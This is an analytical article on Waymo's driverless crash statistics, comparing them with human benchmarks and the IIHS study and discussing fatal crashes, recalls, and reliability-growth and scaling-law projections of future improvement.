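Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has expanded in stages from Phoenix in 2020 to more than ten US cities. Unlike most of its competitors, it publishes its driverless mileage. Its newest figures, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

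The table converts these results to hours using an assumed average speed of 15 mph, which is plausible for city streets, because Waymo's data page doesn't give one. At the 30 mph used for national statistics, the hours would halve. The crash counts were calculated from the percentages and differences on the same page.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo, hours per crash | Humans, hours per crash |
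|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 99,000 | 18,000 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 230,000 | 41,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 6 million | 310,000 |

By these figures, human drivers have injury crashes at five to six times the cars' rate. For serious-injury crashes the ratio is about 19, but that estimate is based on only three crashes by the cars. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone. The count could also rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this row only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the severity as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

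### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The national figures for 2024 give about 0.93, counted per vehicle, which is a quarter of the benchmark. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be only 27% lower than the national figure.

Part of the gap comes from a correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate by about half. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, and the number of injury crashes Waymo claims to have avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. Some correction is fair, since Waymo has to report any alleged injury. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

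Most of the remaining gap comes from location. Waymo uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have many crashes per mile. This local benchmark is a better comparison than the national average, which includes long stretches of empty freeway, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk.

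Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human-driven fleet includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

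The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. NHTSA's figures suggest that careful drivers have roughly half the average rate of crash deaths. If they also had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs.

### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed minor incidents from the robotaxi figures instead of raising the human figures. To do this, they read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

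The result depends on this step. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, 80% more than the human rate of police-reported crashes. Most were trivial. In 41% of the reported collisions between vehicles or with objects in Waymo's newer data, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues kept 64 of the 372 crashes.

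| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

At 15 mph, the totals correspond to one crash every 52,000 hours for Waymo and every 16,000 hours for human drivers. Without the "maybe" cases, Teoh and colleagues would have found 25 crashes and an 88% reduction.

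The Austin result means very little because it is based on two crashes, which are compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

In San Francisco, Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS figures give 76%. The human benchmarks differ even more, with Waymo using 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS 1.27. For the IIHS benchmark, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including its quieter suburbs, and did not correct for under-reporting, so it is probably too low for a fleet that works mainly in the dense centre. Waymo's benchmark may be too high, but its cars have a lower injury crash rate than either.

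Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes across all four cities. According to Claims Journal (2026), Waymo said this confirmed its own earlier figure of 79%. The agreement is partly luck, since the two studies define an injury crash differently. The IIHS figure of 81% leaves out seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity. If all crashes of unknown severity, human and Waymo, had caused injuries, the reduction would be 75%.

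Low speeds may also help Waymo. Nearly half of its 64 crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Low-speed collisions injure fewer people, but crowded streets may produce more collisions per mile. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues could not separate these effects.

About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving. Empty cars don't explain the lower rate of crashes of all kinds, or Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes with airbag deployment.

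### Who caused the crashes

Both comparisons count every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main cause of 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly of another 5. Counting all ten, Waymo's rate over 50 million miles is one crash per 5 million miles, or per 330,000 hours at 15 mph. A comparable human rate would also exclude crashes that the driver didn't cause. If people were the main cause of half their crashes, their rate would be about 2 per million miles, ten times Waymo's.

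Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 later crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, another road user ran into it in some other way. The only crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame happened near a school in Santa Monica, where it braked from 17 to 6 mph before striking a child.

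Most of Waymo's likely mistakes involved stopping. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not yet qualified to use. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance, and two minutes later a driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for over eight minutes. Staying still was wrong in this case, though it would have been right for the Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

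These causes limit the extent to which better software can reduce the totals. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, where its reduction is only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. A robotaxi can avoid braking needlessly, but it can't stop an inattentive driver from rear-ending it at a red light.

### What 271 million miles say about deaths

If no Waymo car had been in a fatal crash, the zero-failure rule would give a 95% upper bound of 3 deaths per 271 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million. The US average for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million, so even that record would barely have shown that the cars are no worse than average. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

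The record isn't perfect, although nobody has attributed a death to Waymo's driving. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal crashes involving its cars by 28 August 2026, none of them judged to be Waymo's fault. Three deaths are known in some detail:

- In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous incident tracker, lists this as the first fatal crash involving a car with no human occupant.
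- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's federal filing, the car was yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the next lane, where another car hit him and drove away.
- In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a man in the road. Police said he fell into the opposite lane and a Waymo then hit him. In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, the company gives a different account, in which the man struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph. The police were still investigating.

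The total is three or four, because the Dallas crash may have happened just after Metzger's count. That crash also falls outside the 271 million miles.

At the national average rate, vehicles would be in 4 or 5 fatal crashes over that distance, regardless of fault. If Waymo's cars were in two, an average fleet would have two or fewer by chance 17% of the time. If they were in three, it would have three or fewer 34% of the time. The evidence that Waymo prevents deaths is therefore still indirect, and comes mainly from its lower rates of serious injuries and airbag deployments.

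### Remote help, freeways and recalls

The crash rates include driving in which people helped the cars. A Waymo car in a confusing situation can request information about its surroundings from a remote agent. Waymo says an independent audit found that this assistance conforms to industry practice and that the cars count as autonomous. Waymo's data page doesn't include how often cars request help, so outsiders can't calculate how long a car drives before needing it.

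The agents' effect on the crash rate could be small or considerable. As an invented example, suppose a car asks for help once every 1,000 miles, and 1 request in 10,000 would otherwise have ended in an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, the agents would have prevented about 27 injury crashes, making the total about 13% lower than without them. The power cut of December 2025 showed that a shortage of help can stop many cars at once.

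Waymo's operational design domain also limits the result. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and the comparison excludes freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities because its cars needed to handle construction zones better. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) adds that federal records showed no Waymo crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the problem did not show up in the crash statistics there. According to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, California also banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company said it was suspending freeway driving everywhere.

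Recalls also reveal faults that an average crash rate can hide. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update filed with NHTSA. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. An earlier recall followed two crashes in December 2023, when two Waymo cars running the same software misjudged the path of the same badly towed pickup truck and hit it minutes apart.

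### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No other operator discloses enough to calculate a comparable rate. US companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

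Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether this reflects careful driving or very little driving. Tesla also removes crash descriptions from its reports, so nobody can apply the institute's method to them. Over roughly the same months, Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility two, but these counts include crashes involving cars with a safety driver on board.

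China's Apollo Go, run by Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles. That is more than Waymo had driven by mid-2025. But the mileage doesn't show how safe the service is, and the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about crashes. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

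### Is Waymo getting better?

We can look for a trend across Waymo's successive releases. ITS Digest's *Waymo Data Shows Autonomous Vehicles Outperforming Humans* gives the result at 7.1 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) gives one for mid-2025. The later rows come from Waymo.

| Driverless miles so far | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
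|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 85% | – |
| 56.7 million | 79% | – |
| Nearly 100 million | – | 91% |
| 170.7 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | 82% | 95% |

The figure for injury crashes has barely changed. Each release includes all earlier miles, which makes recent changes harder to see, but 37% of the miles come from the first half of 2026. If the crash rate had halved in those six months, the figure would have risen to about 85%.

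The steady rise in the serious-injury column may not reflect safer driving. The last three rows are all consistent with a constant total of three crashes, and the percentage rises because mileage grows without any new ones. Even if the true crash rate had stayed the same since December 2025, there would be a 17% chance of no serious-injury crashes in the next 100 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues' yearly figures are more encouraging. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so chance could explain the difference.

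The software can improve while the percentage stays flat, because a company can use better software to drive in more difficult places at the same level of safety. As Waymo moved into harder areas and new cities, its benchmark rose from 2.78 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Also, where other drivers cause most of the crashes, even large improvements in the software change the total only slightly.

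### Reliability growth

Engineers have projected improvement from failure counts since the 1960s. In the most common reliability-growth model, the total number of failures after T miles is

N(T) = a × T^b

and the current failure rate is the slope of this curve, a × b × T^(b−1). If b is 1, the rate is constant. If b is below 1, failures become rarer as engineers find and fix their causes. On a graph with logarithmic scales the curve is a straight line with slope b, which makes it easy to fit.

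Crashes are too rare for this in a small test fleet, so researchers have used disengagements. Waymo's annual reports to California list 341 disengagements in the first 424,000 miles, up to November 2015, and 773 in 4.77 million miles by November 2020. A line through those two points has the slope

b = ln(773/341) / ln(4.77/0.424) ≈ 0.34

so the rate fell roughly as miles to the power −0.66. At that pace a tenfold improvement takes about 32 times the mileage.

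The model predicts one disengagement every 18,000 miles at the end of the period. Waymo reported 21 disengagements over 629,000 miles in the final year, or one every 30,000 miles. The model overestimated the rate, but the reason is unclear. The software may have improved faster than predicted, the test drivers may have intervened less often, or the routes may have been easier. The projection also doesn't measure injuries, because a disengagement doesn't necessarily prevent a crash.

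### Scaling laws for driving

A newer method measures how a network's error falls as researchers give it more training data. In many fields of deep learning the error follows a power law,

error ∝ D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data. Two papers from 2025 studied such laws for driving. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* used 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved as a power law of the computing power spent on training. Results in closed-loop simulation improved as well. The paper also found that, as computing power grows, the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. A developer who follows this rule will find it harder to meet the car's deadlines. Nvidia's *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* trained a simple end-to-end network on between 16 and 8,192 hours and asked how much more data a given improvement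 would take.

Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times as much data, so the amount needed depends heavily on the exponent α. The table shows how many miles that would be, starting from Waymo's 271 million and treating every mile as training data. It also shows how long Shashua's hypothetical fleet of 100,000 robotaxis would take to drive them at a combined 15 million miles a day.

| α | Data for a tenfold cut | Miles | Time for 100,000 robotaxis |
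|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 2.7 billion | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 27 billion | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 2,200 times | 580 billion | 107 years |
| 0.2 | 100,000 times | 27 trillion | 5,000 years |

At α = 0.2, the data needed would equal eight years of all driving in the United States, and the next tenfold cut would take 100,000 times as much data.

These numbers probably overstate how much data is needed, because engineers don't collect miles at random. They search the fleet's recordings for unusual scenes and create more in simulation, so a well-chosen hour can be as useful as thousands of ordinary ones. The numbers probably also overstate how much safety improves as the measured error falls. Both papers measured forecasting errors and simulated driving, and nobody has shown that the rate of real crashes falls with the same exponent.

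Waymo's record doesn't fit a simple law of this kind. Its mileage grew 38-fold, from 7.1 to 271 million miles. With α = 0.5, its injury-crash rate should have fallen by a factor of about six, from 15% of the human rate to 2.5%, but it is now 18%. The 15% figure rests on only three crashes, but even allowing for chance, the rate could have fallen by at most a factor of 2.5.

### The long tail and the march of nines

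In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a reason to expect slow progress. Developers drive until something goes wrong, fix the cause and drive on. This works if a limited number of causes produce most of the failures, but it works badly if the failures come from a very large number of extremely rare causes.

Two hypothetical cars both fail once every 10,000 miles. The first has 100 causes of failure, each occurring once in a million miles. The second has 100,000 causes, each occurring once in a billion miles. Engineers fix every cause perfectly the first time they see it. The share of causes still unseen after T miles is e^(−rT), where r is the rate of a single cause.

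| Miles driven | First car: failures remaining | Second car: failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 271 million | Practically none | 76% |

After 271 million miles, the second car still fails at three-quarters of its original rate, even though its engineers have fixed almost 24,000 problems. Real failures have both common and rare causes, so progress is quick at first and slower later, much as in the power laws above.

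The example is pessimistic because it assumes that each fix helps with only one cause. A network that learns to avoid a fallen ladder may also avoid a fallen mattress. Koopman and the optimists mainly disagree about how far learning carries over from one rare event to another, and total crash rates can't settle that question. Koopman has also argued, as Infobae reports, that company dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

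Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer-vision work for five years, calls improving reliability a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes the same amount of work. By his account, Tesla gained two or three nines while he was there.

Constant work per nine seems more optimistic than a power law, in which each nine needs many times more data than the last. Both can hold if the data grow exponentially. Waymo's total mileage grew from 170.7 million to 271.3 million in the first half of 2026, a rate that doubles it every nine months. If that rate continued and the power-law exponent α were 0.5, each nine would take about five years. But the next nine would require 27 billion total miles by 2031, and growth this fast seldom lasts that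 long.

Koopman's remedy is for the car to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation and do something safe, such as slow down, stop or ask for help, so that developers don't have to foresee every rare event. Waymo's cars already do this, which may be one reason they so rarely hit anybody. This behaviour also leads to the kind of mistake that Understanding AI found most often, in which the car stops where it shouldn't and other drivers have to go round it.
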